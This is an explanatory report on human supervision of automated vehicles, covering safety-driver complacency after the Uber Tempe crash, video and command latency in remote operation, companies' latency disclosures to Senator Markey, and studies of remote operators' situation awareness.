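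The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and respond. At the lower end, the driver would have had to brake within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve. That limit looks conservative, because the NTSB seems to have subtracted the car's full stopping time from the time left before impact, although a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at constant speed in the same time. The stopping-distance formula gives about 2.7 seconds using the NTSB's figures for speed, distance and braking.

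The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. She could still respond to an alarm. About 19 minutes before the crash, the ADS warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control within three seconds.

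The problem went beyond one employee's misconduct. The NTSB named her failure to monitor as the probable cause, but it also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and blamed Uber for doing too little to prevent it. She had completed three weeks of training, driven the route 73 times in automated mode and received a performance award. In the eleven months to February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, even though managers only occasionally checked the videos.

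### Training, crews and monitoring

How well safety drivers perform depends partly on how their employer trains, staffs and monitors them. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. It then removed the second person, which let it run more cars, and had the remaining driver log events on a tablet. The tablet gave the driver a reason to look away from the road, and there was no colleague to notice if the driver looked away too long. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019).

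When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it restored the second person and gave operators at least 30 hours of new training. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. It also installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Waymo also had a fatigue programme for its operators, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

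The NTSB thought Uber's changes began to address the problem but had no measure of how many more errors the new crews would catch. Breaks every two hours may limit fatigue without preventing the decline in vigilance, which mostly happens in the first 15 minutes. A camera can detect that a driver has looked away, but may not detect one who is facing the road but thinking about something else.

Safety drivers also didn't intervene in some later crashes. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) analysed reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, from July 2021 to June 2025. In 38 crashes, a light vehicle with a safety driver aboard ran into an object, animal, pedestrian or parked vehicle ahead. The ADS was still engaged at impact in 21 of them, and the driver had deliberately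 disengaged it in 10. Crash reports omit successful interventions, so they can't show how often safety drivers succeed.

An attentive driver may also have too little time to intervene. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, whose robotaxis carry Uber passengers in Dallas, after 16 crashes. An operator was in the driver's seat in all of them, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026). Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles in August. According to its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the cars could move sideways so suddenly that the operator had "inadequate time to intervene effectively". The company had already restricted these manoeuvres in software updates and was adding a collision warning for operators.

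Operators plausibly had too little time to react to the sudden lane changes. That explanation is less convincing for the other crashes NHTSA described, in which Avride's cars failed to slow for stopped vehicles or hit stationary objects partly blocking the lane. An operator watching the road would often have seen the vehicle or object in advance.

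## What the remote operator sees and how late it arrives

A remote operator works from video that may be a fifth of a second old when it appears, and each command adds a further delay before it reaches the vehicle. The video also lacks depth, the feel of the vehicle's motion and part of the surroundings. The delay and the missing information matter most when the operator is driving the vehicle or watching for its mistakes, and much less when the vehicle has stopped and sent a request for advice.

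### From the scene to the screen and back

When a pedestrian steps off the kerb in front of a remotely driven vehicle, a camera captures the pedestrian in its next frame. The vehicle's computer compresses the frame and sends it over the mobile network, and a computer at the control centre decodes and displays it. The operator notices the pedestrian, decides what to do and moves a pedal or the wheel. The network carries the command back, and the vehicle's controller operates the brakes or steering.

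Glass-to-glass latency is the delay from camera to screen. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) notes that measuring only the network delay understates it, because the camera's frame rate and the video coding add further delay.

In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) timed the loop in a research car in Luxembourg. They attached motion sensors to the operator's steering wheel and the car's. When the car's steering wheel began to turn, a light came on in front of the car's camera, and a sensor on the operator's screen recorded when the light appeared. They took more than 100 measurements on each of two commercial networks, 4G and 5G. The table gives the averages for 5G.

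| Step | Delay |
|---|---|
| Camera captures the frame and passes it on | about 120 ms |
| Vehicle's computer prepares it for sending | 39 ms |
| Network carries it to the operator | 15 ms |
| Operator's computer processes it | 10.5 ms |
| Screen shows it | 8 ms |
| **Scene to screen** | **193 ms** |
| Operator's desk reads and processes the steering input | 15 ms |
| Network carries the command to the vehicle | 10 ms |
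| Vehicle's computer processes it | 10 ms |
| Steering responds | about 270 ms |
| **Operator's wheel to vehicle's wheel** | **306 ms** |
| **Whole loop, without the human response** | **499 ms** |

The camera and the steering accounted for nearly 400 of the 500 milliseconds. Moving from 4G to 5G only cut the median loop delay from 516 to 498 ms, so a faster camera would have helped this car more than a faster network. But Provost and colleagues obtained the camera and steering figures by subtraction. They estimated the video's network delay from the average frame size and the data rate, and any delay this estimate missed would be counted as camera delay in the table. The steering figure comes from one prototype, and another car's steering or brakes could respond much faster.

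A moving vehicle passes from one mobile cell to the next, and its signal varies. Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues sent an automated vehicle's sensor data over 5G in Minneapolis for *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025). Video frames took about 48% longer to arrive when the signal went from good to poor, and up to 85% longer around changes of cell, so a frame that normally arrives in 100 ms could take 185 ms. Streaming a single camera worked in most conditions, but Fezeu and colleagues considered the slowest frames a safety concern because an emergency could happen during the delay.

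Video delay can vary even when the car is parked. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports an earlier test of the Luxembourg car in which glass-to-glass latency averaged 202 ms but ranged from 150 to more than 300 ms within a minute and a half. An average can therefore understate the problem. *Far Out* (Graf, 2024), a dissertation on control desks for remote driving, cites an experiment in which a long, constant delay did less harm than shorter, variable ones. This is presumably because operators can learn to allow for a steady delay but can't anticipate a changing one.

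### What the picture leaves out

Uncompressed video takes up far more data than a mobile network can easily carry. A high-definition camera with 1920 × 1080 pixels, 24 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second produces about 1.5 gigabits every second. Fezeu and colleagues budget 8 megabits a second for a camera, so compression would have to remove more than 99% of the data at that resolution.

Mobile carriers also reserve most of their network capacity for downloads, while a remotely supervised vehicle mainly uploads. On the Minneapolis network that Fezeu and colleagues studied most closely, download speeds averaged 527 megabits a second and upload speeds averaged 78. Sending data from four cameras and a lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, would require an upload speed of about 309 megabits a second.

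Video compression blurs fine detail and adds false edges and blocks. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues, who degraded the video in steps and measured how quickly people reacted to hazards. At a moderate level, participants noticed the poorer picture but reacted about as fast as before. At the two heaviest levels, they reacted significantly more slowly and judged the video unsuitable for remote driving.

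Sending fewer frames also saves data, but it makes movement harder to follow. At 10 frames a second, a pedestrian can move for up to 100 ms before the camera captures the change. Graf cites researchers who recommend at least 10 frames a second for driving and others who suggest 15 for tasks that depend on perception.

A screen shows the remote operator only part of the vehicle's surroundings, a limitation researchers call the keyhole effect. With a narrow view, operators misjudge the vehicle's speed and the position of obstacles, and they lose the side view that drivers use to prepare for a turn. A wider view makes the vehicle seem to move faster, and operators slow down. Wide-angle lenses can provide that view, but they distort the picture.

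Flat screens also remove the depth cues that come from having two eyes, and people tend to underestimate distances on them. Stereoscopic screens restore some depth, but in studies that Graf reviews they increased motion sickness, and in one of those studies they helped only newcomers.

*How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?*, by Hardin, Salvini and colleagues, draws on 16 questionnaires and four interviews with professional remote drivers. The drivers said that speed was hard to estimate without feeling acceleration and braking, and they missed the resistance of the steering wheel. T-junctions could be difficult because a remote driver can't lean forward to see past an obstruction. Operators of heavy goods vehicles wanted an alarm for when a vehicle starts to roll, because slow rolling is hard to see on video. However, some camera views were better than the view from a driver's seat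 and required less head movement.

Sound is technically easy to send, but not every operator gets it. Zoox told Senator Edward Markey, who questioned seven companies in 2026, that its remote staff can hear what the vehicle's microphones pick up. Motional's assistants get only exterior camera and sensor data, with no sound from the cabin. Sound can help an operator notice a siren before the emergency vehicle comes into view. Three of the drivers in Hardin and colleagues' study found sound useful.

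Vehicles can make up for some of these losses by sending a list of the objects the ADS has detected, with their positions and speeds. The list takes little data and gives distances that video can't. But it can't include a pedestrian the ADS has missed, so an operator still depends on the video to notice that kind of error.

### How far the vehicle travels in the meantime

While a picture is on its way to the operator, the vehicle covers a distance equal to its speed multiplied by the delay. At 30 mph, or 13.4 metres a second, a picture 150 ms old shows the vehicle 2.0 metres behind its true position.

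| Speed | 150 ms | 250 ms | 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 km/h (3.7 mph) | 0.3 m | 0.4 m | 0.8 m |
| 10 mph | 0.7 m | 1.1 m | 2.2 m |
| 30 mph | 2.0 m | 3.4 m | 6.7 m |
| 45 mph | 3.0 m | 5.0 m | 10.1 m |
| 65 mph | 4.4 m | 7.3 m | 14.5 m |

The effect on an emergency stop also depends on how long the driver takes to respond and how long the command takes to travel back to the car. The next table compares a driver on board with a remote driver at 30 mph. The comparison assumes that both take one second to respond, uses the delays from the Luxembourg car, and assumes that its brakes respond as slowly as its steering. It leaves out the short delay in an ordinary car's brakes.

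| | On board | Remote |
|---|---|---|
| Picture reaches the person | 0 s | 0.19 s |
| Person responds | 1.00 s | 1.00 s |
| Command takes effect | 0 s | 0.31 s |
| Distance before braking starts | 13.4 m | 20.1 m |
| Distance under hard braking | 10.1 m | 10.1 m |
| **Total** | **23.5 m** | **30.2 m** |

The remote driver needs almost seven metres more to stop. Where a driver on board would stop just short of an obstacle, the remote driver would have only 3.4 metres in which to brake and would hit it at about 24 mph. The gap could be larger, because the remote driver may need longer than a second to recognise a hazard on compressed video.

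### What the companies reported

Senator Edward J. Markey asked the seven companies for their average and worst delays. His office published the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and the last column of the table below converts them into distance.

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case | Distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | — | 2.0 m |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | — | 3.4 m |
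| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | 1.3–1.9 m; worst case 6.7 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | — | 2.7 m |
| Motional, from the vehicle | 300 ms | — | 4.0 m |
| Motional, to the vehicle | 80 ms | — | 1.1 m |
| Zoox | — | 333 ms | Worst case 4.5 m |
| Aurora | None given | None given | — |
| Tesla | None given | None given | — |

These figures are hard to compare. Waymo reports medians, so half of its transmissions take longer. It defines latency as the time needed to transmit a piece of information. A company that measures only the network delay will report a shorter time than one that also includes the camera and screen.

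The latency figures also cover less than Markey asked about, which was how long a vehicle waits for a person to begin helping and how long it then takes to carry out the instruction. Waymo's letter to Markey separates transmission time from the time needed to assign, review and answer a request, and gives the average for the whole exchange as "a matter of seconds". Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* compares the company's connection to the blink of an eye, which is fair for transmission but doesn't describe how long a vehicle waits for an answer.

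Markey's office and Waymo disagree about how much distance matters. Waymo says it matters much less than the route through the network, noting that its American centres have the same latency although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. That is plausible, since a signal crosses 1,000 miles of optical fibre in about 8 ms. But Waymo's foreign centres are in the Philippines, and a signal from Arizona takes at least 60 ms to get there. Distance therefore probably explains more than half of the extra 100 ms.

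Tesla hasn't disclosed how much delay it accepts, which matters more than Aurora's silence because Tesla's operators can take direct control of the car as a last resort, whereas Aurora's assistants can't drive its trucks. Tesla's operators may take over only when the car is at or below 2 mph, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says its software checks the quality of the connection before they take over. At 10 mph, the car travels about 45 centimetres during every 100 ms of delay.

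### How much delay people can drive with

Researchers have proposed many latency limits for remote driving. *Operating in the Unknown* (Jernberg and Andersson, 2025) cites published claims that performance suffers above 170 ms, that 250 or 300 ms is tolerable, and that 500 ms is acceptable for simple tasks at low speed. Above 700 ms, continuous driving appears to be impossible. The limits differ partly because they apply to different tasks.

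Neumeier and colleagues (2019) tested remote driving with delays of 0, 150 and 300 ms on courses that included parking, a double curve and a run between pylons. According to a summary by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, the 150 ms delay made no significant difference. At 300 ms, people drove clearly worse on difficult courses such as the pylons, though they often coped with simple or slow ones. Markey's office cites this experiment when it says that 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. The results support that claim for demanding manoeuvres, but they do not support treating 300 ms as a general limit.

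Jernberg and Andersson tested whether drivers notice the delay. In three simulator experiments, 114 people drove through a town and along faster rural roads with total delays of 74 to 289 ms, and met hazards such as a child running out from behind a bus. Most didn't know that the delay changed between laps, and only three mentioned it unprompted. Others blamed stiff brakes, sensitive steering or their own tiredness. Drivers sometimes felt less in control at 289 ms, but their driving was not much worse.

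These results may understate the danger of delay. The participants drove the same route several times, and many said they had learned where the hazards were. One braked wherever a car might pull out. A remote operator who meets a hazard for the first time can't prepare like that. An operator who mistakes a slow connection for tiredness may also fail to slow down, which is a good reason to show the current delay on the screen.

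In a fourth experiment, 18 people at a laboratory in Stockholm drove a real vehicle on a test track 36 km away. They followed a line, drove a slalom, reversed to a loading dock and parked, with round-trip delays of 155, 295 and 495 ms. Most noticed that something was different at 495 ms, and some assumed the wind had picked up at the track. In preliminary results, they also found driving at that delay significantly more demanding. There was no other traffic, so the experiment didn't test how they would respond to a pedestrian.

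Trautmannsheimer and colleagues varied delay and picture quality together. Twenty-five people each drove a simulated route five times, with roadworks, a rolling box and pedestrians getting off a bus. In four conditions, the researchers added 100 or 300 ms of delay and sent the video at 0.5 or 2 megabits a second. In the fifth, they added no delay and sent the video at 9 megabits a second.

People drove significantly more slowly with the longest delay and worst picture than in the best condition. With the longest delay and the better picture, their average speed stayed within 2 km/h of their average in the best condition. A clearer picture may therefore offset some of the effect of delay on speed, although neither delay nor picture quality alone had a statistically significant effect.

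Longer delays also made people reverse the direction of the steering wheel more often. An operator who turns the wheel and sees no response may turn it further, then have to turn it back. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people controlling a mobile robot slowed down as the delay grew but still strayed further from their path.

Trautmannsheimer and colleagues estimated that people crashed 2.3 times as often with 300 ms of added delay as with 100 ms, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 7.6 times, so it is unclear whether the longer delay increased or reduced crashes. Even without added delay, the simulator took about 413 ms to show the result of a steering input. Every condition was therefore slow, and the experiment couldn't test what happens when a fast system becomes a mediocre one.

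Operators can work with the longest delays at very low speeds. In *When no one is behind the wheel*, Sauvain interviewed Roland Scherwey and Raphael Murri, who led a study for FEDRO, the Swiss federal roads office. Operators drove a delivery vehicle and a shuttle through slalom and parking tests. The operators found network delays of up to 850 ms workable at up to 6 km/h, and could still manoeuvre at 1,000 to 1,250 ms if they concentrated harder. At 6 km/h a vehicle moves 1.4 metres in 850 ms, less than it would cover in 150 ms at 30 mph. Scherwey and Murri had no tested approach for higher speeds.

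Limiting speed is therefore the simplest protection against delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* similarly judged the Luxembourg car's 202 ms latency safe only below 20 km/h, a speed at which the car covers about 1.1 metres in that time. Another approach is to draw the vehicle's predicted position over the video, as Graf's "Predictive Corridor" does. Software can predict the vehicle's own path quite well over half a second, but a child's path is much less predictable. Hardin and colleagues say most companies don't seem to use such displays.

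### When advice can wait

An extra 100 ms of delay makes little difference to an exchange that takes several seconds if the vehicle is stopped and the remote operator only gives advice. The vehicle covers no distance while the image travels to the control centre, and the ADS still does the steering, so the operator can't overcorrect because of a slow response. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says Aurora's trucks should remain safe even if nobody answers, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

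The surroundings keep moving while the operator responds. A cyclist riding at 15 mph covers 1.7 metres in 250 ms but about 34 metres in five seconds. The total time between the scene the operator saw and the arrival of the answer, including thinking time, therefore matters more than the network delay. Markey's office notes that no research or federal standard has established how much latency would make remote assistance dangerous.

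Companies rely on the ADS to check the scene again before it acts. Waymo describes a vehicle that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path. Zoox says its robotaxi would not act on guidance based on an outdated picture if that guidance conflicted with reality.

This works for changes that the ADS can detect and interpret, but it is less reassuring when the vehicle asked for help because it couldn't interpret something. Suppose an assistant sees a police officer wave the vehicle through, but the officer raises a hand to stop it before the answer arrives. An ADS that couldn't understand the first signal may not understand the second. According to Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The vehicle didn't reject the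 incorrect answer. Markey's office says the assistant may have seen an outdated picture, but gives no evidence of it.

Delay matters more if the vehicle keeps moving while it waits for help. Motional says its vehicles are usually stationary or moving very slowly when they receive help. Waymo's vehicles can request advice even when they are able to continue without it, and the ADS keeps driving during the exchange. At 30 mph, a vehicle travels 67 metres in five seconds, and may pass the junction or closed lane that prompted the request before the advice arrives.

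Latency affects safety when a remote monitor is supposed to notice a missed hazard and press a stop button. The monitor then depends on much the same loop as a remote driver, and the vehicle won't have slowed down to wait for help. In the Tempe crash, the pedestrian appeared on the car's video about two seconds before impact. With a half-second loop, a remote monitor relying on that video would have had about 1.5 seconds to recognise her, press the button and let the car brake. Scherwey and Murri say latency has virtually no safety impact on remote assistance or monitoring, because the operator doesn't control the vehicle directly. That is reasonable for a monitor who only reports problems.

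## How a remote operator comes to understand an unfamiliar scene

When a remote assistant accepts a request, the vehicle has usually stopped on a street the assistant wasn't watching. In one experiment, people chose a direction for such a vehicle in about five seconds. In another, people at a full control desk took 40 to 60 seconds to deal with a request. Both experiments used fairly simple scenes, and neither compared remote viewers with people inside the vehicle. They are good evidence that people can handle easy cases from a distance, but not that remote viewers understand a scene as well as someone on board would.

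### The first seconds after connecting

Researchers call an operator's understanding of a scene "situation awareness". The most widely cited definition comes from Mica Endsley, who developed it with military pilots. Her definition has three levels: perceiving what is in the scene, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next.

Suppose a robotaxi has stopped at roadworks. Cones block its lane, a temporary traffic light is red, and a worker is waving. The ADS has detected a person in the road but can't interpret the gesture, so it sends a request to the remote operator.

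The operator first has to find the things that matter, such as the cones, the traffic light, the worker's waving arm and a van approaching from the other direction. They then work out what these mean together. The wave may override the red light, but the worker may be waving to the lorry behind the robotaxi or to the driver of the van. Before answering, the operator also has to predict what will happen if the robotaxi moves. The van might wait, or it might enter the single open lane at the same moment.

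A remote operator could send a robotaxi into a van's path either because they never noticed the van or because they noticed it but assumed it would wait. A wider camera view might help with the first error but not the second.

A safety driver would have seen more of what led up to the scene, including the warning signs and perhaps the worker waving the previous car through. A replay of the approach could give a remote operator some of this history, but watching it takes time, and the scene keeps changing. Operators seem to want a wider view before they act. *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (Mutzenich, 2022), a doctoral thesis in psychology, describes early field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles in which operators responded to a problem by first looking around with the vehicle's cameras, even though this added 18 seconds before they could drive on.

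### When the video, vehicle data and map disagree

The operator has to piece the scene together from several displays. *Human-centered design and evaluation of a workplace* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2024) tested a desk with seven screens at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Three screens show live video, and the others show the vehicle's position and technical state, incoming requests, a map of the area, and a detailed plan of the vehicle's immediate surroundings.

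At the roadworks, the video best shows the worker's gesture and whom it is meant for. Vehicle data can give the distance to the cones and the speed of the van, which are hard to judge on a flat screen. The map shows where the lane leads beyond the cameras' view, but it may still mark the closed lane as open.

In one of the DLR scenarios, a vehicle stops because it has detected an obstacle, but the video shows only a puddle reflecting the buildings along the street. The operator has to recognise the reflection and clear the vehicle to continue.

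The video is right in this case, but an operator who always trusted it would sometimes make a serious mistake. A thin chain across an entrance might disappear in compressed video while the vehicle's lidar still detects it. When the video and the vehicle's detections disagree, it is safer to check another camera or wait for a clearer view. An operator's misreading can cause the vehicle to act wrongly, as happened when a remote assistant gave a Waymo vehicle in Austin incorrect information about a school bus.

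### How researchers measure situation awareness

The best-known way to measure an operator's understanding of a scene is to pause a simulation and ask the operator questions about it, as in Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). In a simulation of roadworks, for example, a researcher might ask what colour the light was, whom a worker was waving to and what a van would do next. The researcher can score the answers against the simulation.

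This method covers only what the researcher thought to ask about, and it depends on the operator's memory. An operator who had checked that no cyclist was coming would get no credit for checking unless a question covered it.

Good questions are also hard to write. Mutzenich tried out 48 questions on 12 people. People could answer one of them, why the sun might be a hazard, without watching the clip. For another, about what was unusual about a bus stop, the intended answer was that a car had parked in it, but some people replied, also correctly, that the stop was a wooden hut. She rewrote or replaced many of the questions before using the set in an experiment.

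She then checked whether people's answers in that experiment fell into groups matching Endsley's three levels. The answers grouped by subject instead, such as hazards or other road users, with questions from different levels mixed together. The sample of 94 was small for this kind of analysis, and the groups explained only 36% of the variation in answers. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a separate score for "foreseeing" measures a separate ability.

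In free reports, people describe the scene in their own words, so researchers don't have to choose questions. These reports can reveal things no researcher would have asked about, but they omit whatever a person noticed and didn't mention, and they favour talkative people.

Eye tracking records where people look and for how long, without interrupting them. It can show that an operator never looked at a van, but not that an operator who looked straight at a waving worker understood the gesture. People also move their eyes differently when they watch a video clip than when they drive, so researchers can't safely judge one by the standards of the other.

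Some researchers ask people to rate their own awareness of the scene. This is quick, but someone who hasn't noticed a van can't account for it in their rating. Misplaced confidence can also be dangerous. Mutzenich cites a study of fighter pilots in which overconfidence predicted worse performance on a simulated mission.

### What people reported from a clip

*Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) used free reports to study what people take from a remote scene. Ten British drivers watched eight clips filmed from a moving car on motorways, main roads, country roads and residential streets. After each clip, they said aloud what was happening and what they expected to happen next.

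When describing what was happening, people talked mostly about the road, the traffic and their own movements. Pedestrians and other vulnerable road users made up 5% of the details they mentioned, and hazards only 1%. Hazards rose to 19% when people described what would happen next. These shares partly reflect what was in the clips, but they suggest that an operator's first description of a scene may leave out what makes it dangerous.

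Participants also differed in how much they said and what they mentioned. One said 90% less than another, and a few never mentioned a refuse truck abandoned on the verge, although its driver might have been on foot further along the road. These differences were fairly consistent from clip to clip. For example, someone who noted the colours and makes of cars in one clip tended to do so in the rest.

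Some reports included things that weren't there. One person described a second roundabout, another said that a car had flashed its lights, and a third reported indicating before passing a parked vehicle, which the clip couldn't have shown. Mutzenich and colleagues attribute this last kind of error to schemas, which are general expectations about how driving usually goes. An operator who has seen many workers wave traffic through might similarly mistake an ambiguous gesture for permission.

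The same habit of filling gaps can be useful. Viewers who saw a delivery van slow down inferred that its driver was looking for an address and would soon stop. This sort of inference may be difficult for an ADS and is one of the main reasons to consult a person.

Participants often combined understanding and prediction in a single thought, for example by describing a bend and the need to slow down for whatever might be behind it. Mutzenich and colleagues conclude that people build the levels of awareness together rather than in order. Descriptions from ten people can't settle this, but it is plausible that an operator begins to predict what the van will do before they have finished looking at the scene, and that the prediction then affects where they look next.

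### Why an extra camera view lowered scores

Drivers are taught to check their mirrors before every manoeuvre, so a rear view seems an obvious thing to give a remote operator. Mutzenich tested whether adding a rear view or sound helped. She recruited 96 experienced drivers online and analysed the results of 94. Each watched 16 clips filmed from a moving car. Four had only the forward view, four added sound, four added a rear view in the top left corner, and four added both. After each clip, participants typed answers to three questions and rated their confidence in each answer.

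Participants answered only about half of the questions correctly. Scores were lower with the rear view, while sound made no significant difference. When Mutzenich counted only correct answers given with high confidence, scores fell by more than a quarter, and the rear view still lowered them significantly.

The effect was small. Mutzenich reports an effect size of 0.01, meaning the rear view accounted for about 1% of the variation in scores. Her test statistics imply about 10% once differences between people are excluded, so the rear view seems to have lowered scores slightly but fairly consistently.

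None of the questions required information from the rear view, because people had to be able to answer every question under all four conditions. The experiment could therefore measure how much the rear view distracted people, but not its benefits. The rear view also covered part of the forward picture, although Mutzenich had checked that it hid nothing relevant to the questions.

The result is a good argument against adding camera views without a reason, but it does little to justify removing the rear camera. An operator dealing with the roadworks may not need the rear view to interpret the worker's wave, but would need it if the robotaxi had to reverse or an ambulance came up behind it. The operator's desk could show this view only when the operator selects it or the proposed manoeuvre requires it.

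Practice might also reduce the distraction. In the earlier free-report study, the rear view confused one participant, who ignored it at first. Once he understood what it was, he felt it helped him remember more.

### Choosing a direction with a headset or a screen

Mutzenich's next experiment came closer to the job of a remote assistant. She parked a car in front of obstacles and filmed all around it with a camera on its roof. The 60 clips included roadworks, diversions, closed gates, dead ends, objects in the road and, in a few, construction workers directing traffic by hand. Participants imagined that an automated vehicle had stopped in each scene, and pressed a key to send it forward, left, right or into reverse.

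Fifty-two drivers with an average of 26 years' driving experience took part, and 47 provided usable data. Each driver watched half of the clips in a virtual reality headset and half on a 27-inch monitor. They looked around by turning their heads when wearing the headset and by dragging the picture with a mouse when using the monitor.

| | Headset | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to decide | 4.65 s | 5.81 s |
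| Horizontal field of view | about 90° | about 60° |
| Way of looking around | Turning the head | Dragging with a mouse |

The odds of a correct decision were also about twice as high with the headset, but the difference in accuracy was probably smaller than this suggests, because people were highly accurate with the monitor too. For example, if they had been right 90% of the time with the monitor, doubling the odds would have raised this to about 95%.

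The eye-tracking data showed that people divided their attention differently among the four quarters of the scene when they used the headset. The headset may have changed how they searched, but the data don't establish that this change made them more accurate.

The headset's advantage may have come partly from comparing it with a display on which operators had to drag the picture round with a mouse, which takes time. An operator with several fixed screens can look to the side without touching anything. The headset also showed more of the scene at once. In an earlier experiment that Mutzenich describes, Georg and colleagues found no significant difference in awareness between a headset and conventional monitors, but sharper video improved decisions about whether to continue. Headsets can cause nausea and headaches, and Mutzenich recommends them only for short periods.

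Five seconds is the best figure available for how quickly someone can understand an unfamiliar stopped vehicle's situation, but it applies to a narrow task. Participants knew that one of four answers was correct. Mutzenich also told them that they could answer before the move was safe, because the vehicle would wait for a suitable moment. At the roadworks, a participant could have pressed "forward" without noticing the van. An operator who had to decide whether to move immediately would also need to judge the van's speed and the worker's intentions, which would presumably take longer.

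### Engineers at the DLR desk

Schrank and colleagues studied the whole process of handling a request. They tested their desk on 41 people and analysed complete data from 34, aged 23 to 31. All had the engineering qualifications German law requires of a technical supervisor. An earlier DLR project had tested a simpler click-through version of the desk on a single screen, with positive results.

Participants dealt with three situations in simulated video: clearing a vehicle to drive through a puddle, drawing a path around a parked vehicle, and choosing a new route when a road was closed. In some trials they also did a memory task, which stood in for other work an operator might have to do at the same time. They heard a digit every five seconds and said whether it matched the previous one or, in the harder version, the one before that.

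The table gives averages. The awareness scale runs from −5 to 13 and the workload scale from 1 to 21.

| | No second task | Easier second task | Harder second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to accept the request | 7.0 s | 6.2 s | 6.1 s |
| Time to resolve the puddle | 33 s | 29 s | 34 s |
| Time to resolve the parked vehicle | 51 s | 47 s | 54 s |
| Time to resolve the road closure | 46 s | 45 s | 54 s |
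| Self-rated awareness | 7.6 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Self-rated workload | 6.5 | 8.7 | 10.3 |

The second task significantly affected awareness ratings, accounting for about 46% of the variation once differences between people and situations are set aside. It accounted for about 19% of the variation in how long people took to resolve requests. People were significantly slower with the harder memory task than with the easier one, but not significantly slower than with no memory task.

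Practice may have hidden part of the slowdown. Participants always did the trials without a second task first, so they had already dealt with each situation several times before they had to remember digits. That could explain why they were slightly faster with the easier memory task than without one. The times also depend on the length of the simulated scene and the number of steps at the desk, so they are a poor measure of how long people needed to understand what was happening.

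Schrank and colleagues concluded that participants gained sufficient awareness even with the second task, because their ratings stayed above the middle of the scale. The ratings are weak support for this conclusion. The score is how well people feel they understand the situation, minus the demands on their attention, plus the attention they feel they have available. A memory task increases the demands, so it can lower the score without changing understanding. The score can also stay high when someone has misunderstood the scene.

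The experiment also did not score whether participants had understood the scene correctly. Each request came with a suggested action, such as giving clearance. The puddle scenario always involved a harmless reflection, so a participant who approved the suggestion without looking would have finished quickly and made no mistake. A harder test would include trials where the water hides a deep hole or the suggested action is wrong.

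The study shows that qualified newcomers can learn to use such a desk quickly. Participants explored it for five to ten minutes, followed a guided run through each situation, and later rated it as easy to use. They then worked through routine requests while getting nearly all the digits right.

### Hazard cues drawn on the video

Software could point out things that people miss on a screen. Srinivasan, Tribulowski and Lindner (2024) tested this in *Evaluation of Different HMIs to Improve Operator Hazard Perception and User Experience* by drawing graphics over video, a form of augmented reality. Their 37 participants sat at three large monitors with a steering wheel and pedals and imagined they were controlling a vehicle remotely. They watched 15 half-minute clips of real streets, nine of which contained a planned hazard. The clips had either no cues, boxes around possible hazards, or boxes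 with a warning sign.

Some hazards were people behaving carelessly, such as a pedestrian who was looking at a phone and then crossed the road. Others appeared suddenly from behind a parked car or a fence. In the third group, a visible object was a sign of a danger that wasn't visible. For example, a toy car lying between parked cars meant that a child might run out.

Boxes made the task feel easier, lowering average difficulty from 2.74 without cues to 2.18 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). The effect was small (Kendall's W = 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1), and adding a warning sign made no further difference. Cues did not significantly change people's judgments of how critical the situations were.

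Participants were also more likely to identify the hazard when they had a cue. This effect was small overall (Cramér's V = 0.16, also on a scale from 0 to 1) but moderate for objects such as the toy car (V = 0.31). The other two groups, taken separately, showed no significant improvement. Six people found the boxes around objects misleading, and seven didn't regard an unattended pushchair or parked bikes as a hazard. A box can draw the operator's attention to a toy car, but the operator still has to infer that a child may be nearby.

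The researchers knew where the hazards were, which is the main weakness for remote supervision. An ADS can't draw a box around a pedestrian it has missed, and boxes around other objects may draw attention away from the person in danger. Such cues are therefore more useful for answering a request than for noticing the ADS's errors. Srinivasan and colleagues also recorded reaction times but didn't analyse them in this paper, so it is unclear whether people with cues would have braked sooner.

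### Why the results are hard to reconcile

Mutzenich's online viewers got about half of their questions wrong, while the DLR engineers reported fairly good awareness even when they were busy with something else. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Mutzenich tested what people understood and the DLR experiment asked them to rate their own awareness. The same people might have done badly on Mutzenich's questions and still rated themselves highly in the DLR experiment.

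Neither group consisted of working remote operators. The engineers had suitable degrees but only brief practice with the desk. Experience probably matters, because in research Mutzenich cites on drivers taking over from automation, novices could take eight seconds longer than experienced drivers to regain awareness. Trained operators may do considerably better than these volunteers, particularly in situations they see every day.

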